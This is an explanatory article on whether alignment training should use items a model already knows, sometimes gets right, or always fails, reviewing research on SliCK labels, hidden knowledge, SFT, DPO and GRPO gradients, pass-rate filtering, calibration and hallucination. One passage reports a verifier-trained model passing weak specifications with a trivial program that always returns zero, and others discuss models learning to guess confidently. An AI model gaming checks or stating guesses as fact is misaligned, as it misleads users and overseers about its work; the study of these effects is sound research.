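# Should alignment training concentrate on what a model already knows, guesses at, or cannot do?

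## What counts as known, uncertain or beyond a model's reach?

Alignment training turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions, gives useful answers and admits what it does not know. Developers train the model on large sets of items, such as questions, mathematical problems and pairs of answers to compare. Before this training starts, the model can already handle some items, gets others right only occasionally, and never gets the rest right. Developers can choose which of these groups to train on, and the choice appears to affect how often the finished model invents facts, how far users can trust its confidence, and how it copes with unfamiliar questions. It is hard to tell which group an item belongs to, but developers need to do so before they can compare the options.

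A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great many facts, but it is still trained only to continue documents and may well follow a question with another question. Pre-training takes up most of the calendar time. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger model in the Olmo 3 family, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 47 days to pre-train, compared with about 9 days for everything that followed.

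Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts with target answers written by people or other language models. It pushes the model towards reproducing these answers, even when they contain facts that the model did not learn in pre-training.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A human or machine judge marks one answer as better, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the version used in Olmo 3, trains the model directly on the pairs. An older method first uses the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how good an answer is, and then uses its scores for reinforcement learning.

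In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. A reward model, or a program that checks the result, scores each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers already select prompts by difficulty at this stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, mentions that the team removed prompts whose pass rate was too high to teach the model much.

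### Sorting items by pass rate

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and software uses them to pick one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. Because sampling can produce different answers to the same question, a model's pass rate on an item, written p, is the share of its sampled attempts that are correct.

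A *known item* is one that the model gets right in nearly every attempt, so p is close to 1. An *uncertain item* is one it gets right in some attempts and wrong in others. A *failed item* is one it never gets right in the attempts sampled. Each label describes one model before the training in question.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced SliCK, a procedure for classifying factual questions by how well a model knows the answers. They tested a Google base model, PaLM 2-M, on short questions built from the Wikidata database. Because a base model does not reliably answer questions, they put four solved examples of the same type before each one. They used 10 different random sets of examples and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers with each set, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then compared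 every answer with the correct one and used the counts to sort the questions into four categories.

| SliCK category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Published example | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | play no part | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | known |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | play no part | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda; some greedy answers were Belmopan) | uncertain |
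| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist; greedy answers included film director and actor) | uncertain |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County; answers included Louisiana and Texas) | failed |

These categories correspond closely, but not exactly, to known, uncertain and out-of-reach items, because the model could still answer a HighlyKnown question wrong a few times in random sampling. About a third of the 81,700 training questions were Unknown and about a quarter were HighlyKnown, but the shares varied widely by question type. HighlyKnown questions made up 56% of those about which country a place is in and 5% of those about where a person was born.

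There is no independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked their labels indirectly. They fine-tuned the model on other questions, then tested it on the ones they had labeled Unknown. No version answered more than 3.2% of them correctly. This is good evidence for the Unknown label, at least for this one model and for questions with short answers.

### Why the labels are fragile

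An item's label depends heavily on how many times the model attempts it. If a model gets an item right with probability p and its attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, that probability is 82% for ten attempts and 4% for 160. A study with ten samples would therefore usually call the item failed, while SliCK would usually call it WeaklyKnown. Ten attempts can also make an item look fully known, since a model with a true pass rate of 90% gets all ten right about a third of the time. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) ran only five trials per task on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools), and point out that a single changed outcome moves the measured pass rate by 20 percentage points.

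Many studies use only two groups, so the cut-off between them also matters. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sample ten answers to a question and treat it as known if the share of correct answers reaches a chosen threshold. In their example, the question asks which main character in "Lord of the Rings" is a dwarf, and three of the ten answers correctly name Gimli. The question therefore counts as known at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5.

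The text around the question also affects the answer. PaLM 2-M named Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District after some sets of examples and Punta Gorda after others. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten sets to classify questions, the fine-tuned model did better on those in the Unknown category, which suggests that some were misclassified. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), puts such facts in a separate category, "prompt-sensitive known knowledge".

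Labels also become outdated as training proceeds, so items sorted only once, at the start, may end up in the wrong category. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) set aside a group of HighlyKnown questions and fine-tuned a small model on other facts, half of them new to it. Accuracy on those questions peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts.

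### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

A model with a pass rate of zero on a question may still store the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model stores but does not express. They paired each correct answer to a question with each wrong one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. An internal score can use the activity inside the network, which the researchers read with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A model has *hidden knowledge* when the internal score ranks answers better than any external score does.

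The researchers ran this experiment on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with about 1,700 questions and 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe found more knowledge than the external scores in all three models, by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate when the researchers added it to the list. The share fell to 7.2% when they counted only the questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

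One of their cases is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo", which the graders accepted, about 1%. It never produced "Volvo Buses". Correct answers ranked above incorrect ones in three of eight pairs by the model's probability and in all eight by the probe. With a pass rate of about 1%, the question strictly counts as uncertain, though a study with ten samples would most likely have classed it as failed.

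Recognizing an answer someone else has supplied is easier than producing it, and a right answer can rank first on a short list by luck. The 9% figure is therefore better evidence that such facts exist than of how many there are.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reach a similar view of much larger models without looking inside them. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the passage that precedes it in the article. It *knows* the fact if it can answer four questions about it, two in the original text's direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk club?). Each test uses eight samples, and more than half of the gradable ones must be correct. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded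 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, this fell to 11–12%.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The definitions do not explain why reasoning helps more with encoded facts than with others. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of those it did not encode. We would expect this if the encoding test detects something real. Rewording a question made no significant difference overall, but reversing it did, with GPT-5's recall of encoded facts falling from 82.9% to 74%.

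So the items a model fails include both facts it never stored and facts it stored but fails to recall. It can recall some of the stored facts once it has room to reason.

### Failed items and their lookalikes

An *unanswerable item* is a question that nobody could answer from the information available, whereas a failed item is one that a particular model cannot answer but someone else could. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* makes much the same distinction, between knowledge that a specific model lacks and knowledge that no human has. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions of the form "who wrote this paper?" about papers from 2023, too recent for their model to have seen. Those are failed items, since a person could look up the answers in a library. The agent tasks of Tian and colleagues, by contrast, depend on private conventions, such as whether a calculation uses a baseline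 of 235 or 240. Across fifteen tasks, the agent passed 68% of trials when it had the document with the conventions and 0% when it did not. The same instructions were answerable with the document but unanswerable without it, because no amount of skill could have supplied the missing conventions.

How hard a question is for people is a poor guide to whether a model can answer it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time, answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. A child can see that there is one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hides the letters, and a related model that spells the word out first counts correctly. Few people could name the founder of Science of Mind, but that was a HighlyKnown item for PaLM 2-M.

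Grading errors are another problem. SliCK counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed this test, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right at a different level of detail. Extra sampling does not fix this, because a model that always words the correct answer differently from the reference will fail every time. The reference answer or the question can also be at fault. SliCK's own example of an Unknown fact concerns Benedict in Hubbard County, Minnesota, but Kansas and Nebraska also have towns called Benedict and the question does not specify which one it means, so it is arguably closer to an unanswerable question.

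### The outcomes at stake

*Hallucination* here means a plausible false statement presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kaplan and colleagues define the term more narrowly, counting only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. If a model invents a birthday it never knew, that counts as a hallucination only under the first definition, so error rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

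*Honesty* means saying what one has grounds to believe and admitting what one does not know. An honest answer can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues imagine a model whose training texts name Abraham Lincoln as the first president of the United States; if the model repeats this, it is wrong but faithful to what it learned. Honesty permits *abstention*, which is declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know", but not *over-abstention*, which is declining questions that the model could have answered correctly.

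*Generalization* is how training carries over to items outside the training set, whether those items are similar to the training items or quite different. Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on twelve types of question, such as where a place is located, then tested it on new questions of those types and on seven types left out of training, such as who founded an organisation.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A language model's confidence can be either the probability it assigns to an answer or a figure it states in words.

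Two measures are common, and for both of them lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, skips the groups. It is the average of (c − y)² over all answers, where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three invented models, with ten questions each, show how the measures can disagree.

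| Model | Correct | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 60% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 30% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| C | 3 of 10 | 90% on the correct answers, 10% on the wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Model A is accurate but badly calibrated, with a Brier score of (9 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.18. Model B is wrong most of the time but perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. Its confidence doesn't help a user identify its three correct answers. Model C is the more useful of the two weak models because a user can discard every answer given at 10% confidence and keep only correct ones, yet ECE ranks it below B. Reporting ECE alone can hide this advantage.

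Even a well-calibrated model can hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a pre-trained model whose probabilities are calibrated to its training text must state falsehoods at a certain rate about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that cannot be inferred from patterns in the data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. A model can avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but then it is no longer calibrated in this sense.

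## Which items does each training method learn most from?

Even if developers train on every item, the model learns more from some than from others. Training moves the parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction that improves the training objective fastest, and each item's share of a step depends on how the model already handles it. Items the model fails get the largest share in SFT but none in the most common form of reinforcement learning for checkable tasks. DPO weights all pairs equally at first, but the weights become unequal as training continues.

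### Supervised fine-tuning

For each token of the target answer, the SFT loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives that token. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores, called logits, one for every possible token. Each training step pushes the target token's logit up in proportion to 1 − q and pushes the other logits down by the same total amount. The push is 0.05 when q is 95% and 0.99 when q is 1%, about twenty times as strong. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much an item alters the model, because the change deeper in the network also depends on other things.

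In SliCK's question about where Benedict is, the target answer is "Hubbard County." A model that puts most of its probability on Louisiana or Texas gives "Hubbard" very little, so this part of the answer gets almost the maximum push. "County" is easy to predict once "Hubbard" is in place, so it gets almost none. Training on a failed item therefore acts mostly on the few tokens where the target differs from the model's guess.

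The quantity 1 − q measures how unexpected the text is, which is not quite the same as whether the model knows the fact. If the model knows the answer but would have worded it differently, the unfamiliar wording still produces a large update. Updates shrink as q rises, so known items soon contribute very little, and failed items account for most of the remaining change until the model can reproduce their answers.

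### Direct preference optimization

DPO measures progress against a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For a pair with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, the margin is

m = β × [log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − log(π(b) / π_ref(b))]

where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from the reference model, and β is a constant that the developers choose. The margin is positive if training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient carries the weight σ(−m). That weight is about 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.5 at 0 and 0.88 at −2.

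Before DPO training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however well or badly the model would have answered the question. During training, pairs lose weight as the model learns to separate them. The pairs it does not learn to separate keep their weight, either because the two answers are almost equally good or because the label is wrong, which matters when developers choose training data.

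This formula does not include pass rate, so a pair built from a failed item can reach a large margin while the model still fails that item.

### Reinforcement learning with groups of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and compares them with one another. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, give the usual formula for an answer's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training reinforces or suppresses it:

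advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model samples eight answers. If only one is right, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. With four right and four wrong, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group's rewards, though some versions of the method still apply a penalty to keep it close to its starting point.

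The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and it peaks at a pass rate of 50%. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, the training signal varies less among groups with both right and wrong answers than this suggests. In a group of eight answers, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 when one answer is right and to 8 when four are. Whether the group is mixed at all matters most. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the probability that a group of K independent answers is mixed as 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

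The table compares this with SFT, treating the answer as a single token whose probability equals the pass rate.

| Pass rate p | Push in SFT (1 − p) | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |

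At a pass rate of 1%, GRPO needs about thirteen groups, or roughly a hundred answers, to get one mixed group. Groups of sixteen raise the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 15%, but each one takes twice as many answers. On failed items, SFT supplies the right answer, whereas GRPO can only reinforce one that the model has produced itself.

Developers can give harder items more weight in GRPO by changing the denominator of the advantage. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, divided by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation when training Zyphra's reasoning model ZAYA1-8B. If one answer in eight is right, it then gets an advantage of 7 and each wrong answer gets −1. If seven of the eight are right, each of those gets only 0.14. The total push becomes proportional to 1 − p, as in SFT, except that a group with no right answers still contributes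 nothing.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory by measuring the size of each question's gradient during GRPO training. Gradients were small for very easy and very hard questions and larger in between, as the formula predicts. But among questions of similar difficulty, gradients were larger where the model's answers had high entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

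### Filtering by pass rate

Uniform groups, in which all answers are right or all are wrong, can make up much of a training run. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a pool of about 17,000 math problems, and after 1,000 steps about 53% of its groups were uniform.

The practice of discarding such groups during training comes largely from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which calls its method dynamic sampling. The system samples answers to a batch of questions, discards the uniform groups and draws more questions until the batch contains only mixed ones. It needs no labels from before training, because the current model's answers determine which groups stay. But it must generate answers before it can discard them, and DAPO sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions at a time.

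Filtering the questions once, before training, takes less compute. Wu and colleagues compared one such filter with dynamic sampling, their own method HIVE, and GRESO, an earlier method that uses each question's past rewards to predict whether it is worth sampling again. HIVE narrows the list using past rewards and entropies, then runs the current model once over the text of each remaining question and keeps the half with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six math benchmarks.

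| Model | Dynamic sampling | Fixed filter | GRESO | HIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.1 | 24.5 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.1 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 59.7 |

Dynamic sampling generated far more answers than the fixed filter, so comparing only those two would prove little. GRESO is a fairer comparison because it generated the same number of answers as the fixed filter on every model, and it still scored between 1.2 and 9.4 points higher. The fixed filter probably did worse because its labels became outdated, since Wu and colleagues saw many questions change between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000. HIVE improves on dynamic sampling mainly by using less computation. On the largest model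 in the table, it cut sampled answers from 13.1 million to 3.9 million and total training time from 198 hours to 86.

The ZAYA1-8B team used both kinds of filter. Its first reinforcement learning stage drew on 84,604 problems with earlier pass rates of at most 75%, most far lower, and applied dynamic sampling to groups of 16. The next stage used 400 programs that generate puzzles of adjustable difficulty. For each program, the team searched for the setting at which the model solved about half the puzzles. During training, the system made the puzzles harder when the pass rate exceeded 70% and easier when the model solved none. The 50% target comes from the theory of testing, where a right-or-wrong question provides the most information about ability when p(1 − p) is largest, with p the probability of a correct answer. Washbourne and colleagues did not test the effect of removing individual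 stages or filters, so their report is weaker evidence of how much these methods help than of what developers do.

Filtering by difficulty can matter for open-ended tasks too. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewrote chat requests so that another language model could mark the answers against a checklist of specific criteria. They kept 8,000 requests on which the starting model's pass rate was between 20% and 50%, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them with GRPO. Its score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Without the filter, its score fell from 71.0 to 69.7.

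The filter's benefit was smaller or absent on other benchmarks. On ArenaHard's creative writing prompts, training on the unfiltered set still raised the score from 51.6 to 56.1, compared with 58.9 for the filtered set. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions about format, the model trained without the filter scored half a point higher.

### How hard should the items be?

The formulas treat pass rates of 5% and 95% alike. As the model improves, though, an item that starts at 5% can move through the middle of the range and produce more mixed groups, while one that starts at 95% soon produces only uniform groups. This is a reason to favor the harder side of the uncertain range, as Zyphra's cap and QUBRIC's band both do.

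*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) takes this argument furthest. It compares easy, medium, hard and random training sets for GRPO and recommends the problems that the base model fails most often, because these keep producing groups with both correct and incorrect answers for longer. This explanation applies only to problems that the model sometimes solves. When Chen and colleagues built their own hard training set, they chose the problems with the lowest pass rates but left out any that the model had failed in all four sampled attempts. Every problem in the set therefore had a measured pass rate of 25%.

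Zhang and colleagues also tested QUBRIC with requests from a harder band, with pass rates of 10–30%, and an easier one, with pass rates of 40–60%, instead of the original 20–50%. They scored all the models again with a newer judge, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, the original band scored 71.2, the harder band 69.9 and the easier band 70.3, all above the starting model's 68.6. On a legal reasoning benchmark, the easier band came first, with 42.9 against 41.3 for the original. The harder band supplied only 3,500 requests, less than half as many as the original, so its weaker ArenaHard results could reflect the smaller amount of data. These results probably don't give developers a reason to copy the 20–50% range exactly.

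Tan's study of formal verification shows how badly training can go when right answers are scarce. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with software that proves whether a program meets its specification. In the first run, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But many of the specifications were too weak. One task about packing cowbells required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned zero passed. Tan then had a language model rate a wider pool of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 with faithful and non-trivial specifications.

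On the cleaner tasks, held-out reward climbed from 0.3% to 24.7% by step 120, then fell to 9.7% by step 150. Reward on the training tasks also fell, which counts against ordinary overfitting. Tan attributes the drop to the filter, which removed easy ways to earn reward and left too few tasks with mixed results. The starting figure makes this plausible. If 0.3% were the pass rate on every task, only about 2% of groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures, although Tan also gave partial credit to programs that compiled without passing the proof.

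Scarce reward explains slow learning better than it explains why a model would lose more than half of its gains. The result also comes from a single run that changed both the answer format and the tasks, and Tan chose the tasks by quality rather than pass rate. It is a reason to be cautious about small, difficult training sets, but weak evidence about failed items in particular.

### Hints and corrections

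If a model rarely solves a problem, developers can reveal part of the solution. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model split the reference solution to each math problem into steps and rate how important each step was. They included the most important steps in the training prompt as hints, with more hints for harder problems. During training, they removed the hints one at a time, starting with the least important, until the model being trained had to solve the problem unaided.

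A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.5% on six math benchmarks before training with this method and 62.6% after. The choice of hint made a large difference. Giving the first half of the solution produced only 56.5%, apparently because that half covered routine steps and missed the difficult one. Leaving the hints in place throughout produced 60.8%.

The choice of problems also mattered. Training only on hard problems gave 58.6%, a random selection gave 61.3%, and problems with moderate pass rates gave the full 62.6%. The hard set included problems that the model could not solve, while the best version of the method dropped every problem with no correct answer in the initial samples. This experiment mostly shows that hints help the model learn more from uncertain items, though they might well turn failed items into uncertain ones too.

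Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, trained a model to correct its own mistakes. Plain GRPO gives zero reward both to a slip in the last line of a calculation and to a hopeless approach. Their method, CIPO, puts a wrong attempt back into the prompt and asks the model to try again. A near miss is easier to repair, so the group of second attempts is more likely to include both right and wrong answers. CIPO also replays some correct attempts and penalizes the model if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

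On a 4-billion-parameter model, CIPO averaged 64.4% on six math benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 59.8% with eight answers per question and 61.1% with sixteen. The sixteen-answer run is the fairer comparison because CIPO samples extra answers for its corrections, and CIPO leads it by 3.3 points. When a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct, CIPO averaged 85.6% on three math competitions, against 79.4% for the best GRPO run. This is some evidence that CIPO extended the range of problems the model could solve at all.

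However, a model can fail an attempt at a question it sometimes gets right. When choosing attempts to replay, CIPO prioritizes questions with moderate pass rates, so most of its corrections probably concern questions like these.

Corrections seem to work less well when the task is far beyond the model's ability. In a later experiment, Tan gave a 30-billion-parameter model the verifier's error messages and up to three further tries at each Dafny program. The first attempt failed in 558 logged training episodes, and only 14 of these ended with a program that passed. In more than half of the 558, the model eventually submitted empty or nearly empty code. Performance on held-out tasks improved during training, but almost all the successes came on the first attempt.

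### Selection without pass rates

Measuring pass rate takes a lot of compute, and pass rate misses much of what a model could learn from a problem. Chen and colleagues instead scored problems by activity inside the model. They switched off each of a model's 784 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text of 50 competition-style problems and 50 trivial ones. They then selected 46 heads that mattered especially for the competition problems. A training problem's score is the strength of these heads' activity as the model reads the problem, adjusted for length.

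The score explained only 1.6% of the variation in pass rates, so it was not just another measure of difficulty. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the tenth of the problems with the lowest scores. Over five runs, this training beat training on random problems by 2.0 points on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 2.9 on undergraduate science problems and 1.6 on an olympiad benchmark. It also beat training on problems chosen by pass rate, whether hard or easy, on these three benchmarks. On the hardest competition problems, it did 1.6 points worse than random selection.

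These gains are fragile. One of the five runs was far better than the others, and without it the gain on GSM8K falls to about one point. Training on problems that scored highly on 46 randomly chosen heads gave almost the same GSM8K result as training on the low-scoring problems (85.7% against 85.8%). For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, high-scoring problems worked better than low-scoring ones. In a narrower pool of olympiad problems, the score made no detectable difference.

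A more robust lesson from the training results is that a high share of mixed groups may not improve performance on the problems developers care about, even though it means the model is learning something from most of its practice. The low-scoring problems earned an average reward of just 0.27, yet produced the best results on two of the benchmarks. A set that other researchers had selected for how well its rewards tracked the model's progress earned 0.78, and only about 7% of its groups were uniform, but it did worse than random selection on the hardest competition problems.

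### Missing measures of honesty

All these studies evaluate their training sets mainly by accuracy or by another model's rating of the answers. None of their main comparisons tests whether filtering changes calibration or the model's willingness to abstain. Ren and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing this with a benchmark on which models judge whether given answers are correct. CIPO raised the average score from 71.4 to 75.5, but plain GRPO reached 75.2, and the benchmark does not measure how confident the model is in its own answers.

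Zhang and colleagues counted one kind of hallucination in a separate experiment with a shopping assistant. When trained with rewards for simple checkable properties, the assistant made up product identifiers in 11.3% of cases. Rewards based on a checklist tailored to each request made it more helpful but raised the rate to 29.5%. Adding five general rules, including one against inventing products, lowered the rate to 7.7%. These versions differed in their rewards but not in how training items were filtered, so they cannot show whether the choice of items affects hallucination.

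In another example, an automatic rewriting step produced a question about what a customer demanded in a complaint email, but didn't supply the email. The checklist required the model to say that it couldn't see the email. The model tried to answer in all four samples, so all four failed and GRPO had nothing to reinforce. A pass-rate filter would discard this unanswerable question along with those that are merely too hard, and the model could go on making up the contents of emails it hasn't seen. Rewarding the model for abstaining can change this only if it abstains in at least some of its samples.

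## Why would correct answers that a model does not know teach it to guess?

SFT pushes a model hardest towards the answers to which it assigns the lowest probability, including correct answers to questions it gets wrong. Since at least 2021, several researchers have argued that even correct answers can teach a model to make things up, because a model that lacks a fact is trained to write the same sentence as a person who knows it.

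### Copying someone who knows more

SFT is a form of behavior cloning, which means training a system to copy what a demonstrator did in each situation. The demonstrator can be a person or a stronger language model. The argument has four steps:

1. The demonstrator knows things that the model does not.
2. The demonstrator's answers state these things plainly, and nothing in the text marks them as facts that the model lacks.
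3. The model can't recall a missing fact, but it can still lower its loss by giving some probability to every answer that would fit and by copying the confident wording.
4. The habit carries over to new questions. When the model doesn't know an answer, it picks a plausible one and states it as plainly as the demonstrator would have.

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training question that asks when John Estes was born, with the answer 1987. Suppose the model has never come across Estes and considers 50 birth years equally plausible. Any year it samples then has a 2% chance of being right. But if it answers "1962", a reader can't tell from the answer that it is a guess.

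In symbols, let h be the information that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. The model learns to give an answer the probability

P(answer) = Σ_h P(answer | h) × P(h)

where P(h) is the model's own estimate of how likely each version of the missing information is. Sampling from this sum amounts to picking one version of h at random and then writing as confidently as someone who had looked it up. The model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated all the while, since it gives each year 2% and is right 2% of the time. A user, however, sees only one sentence and not the probabilities behind it.

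Developers could in principle prevent this failure by putting everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, but people rely on far more background knowledge than they could list. The model then guesses whatever the developers forget, with no sign that it is guessing. A difference in skill can cause the same problem. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit will skip the calculator on sums it can't do. Even more capable models have this problem wherever the demonstrator knows more than they do.

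### When the demonstrator knows less

In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman compared what a model learns in pre-training to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. He argued that if the graph already links Star Wars to science fiction, a training question about the film's genre teaches the model to output what it knows. But if the graph has no entry for the spin-off film about Han Solo, training the model on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to guess.

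A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes the opposite problem. The model may learn to ask for information it already has, or to withhold explanations it could have given. Schulman warned that training on incorrect answers can make a model withhold information. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that a small open model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to make up answers when only ChatGPT knew the real one, and to decline questions that only the small model could have answered.

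Goldberg's account most needs evidence that a model trained on answers it doesn't know generalizes from them, and so learns to make things up. It may instead memorize those answers, which does no harm but teaches it little. One reader of the post objected that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters updates its stored facts too, much as pre-training does, so the model might just learn that the film is called "Solo". Another pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, in which versions trained only with SFT hallucinated less than the base models. That comparison doesn't settle the question, because it did not vary whether the model already knew its training answers.

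Schulman and Goldberg both saw reinforcement learning as the remedy, because it gives low scores to a model that habitually guesses wrong. Schulman suggested that SFT could teach a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning could teach it when to express it. Goldberg argued that reinforcement learning is necessary, because nobody knows what the model knows and so can't write suitable target answers. That argument is too strong if developers can estimate what a model knows by sampling its answers before training.

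### The blind-guess hypothesis

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a prediction that they could test. They call a question unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that the pre-trained model lacks. The model has few useful associations to build on for such items, so it struggles to learn each answer separately. But it can reduce its loss by learning a single distribution of answers that does as well as possible across all of them:

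P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar training items

Here L is the training loss and sᵢ is the target answer, or the reward function, for item i. Kang and colleagues call this distribution a "blind guess" because it does not depend on the question. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

In SFT, a model that doesn't know the answers gets the lowest average loss by matching its probabilities to how often each answer appears. Suppose the answers to a set of unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are half B and half C. A model that gives B and C 50% each has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over all four options gives ln 4, or 1.39, and putting 97% on B and 1% on each of the others gives 2.32.

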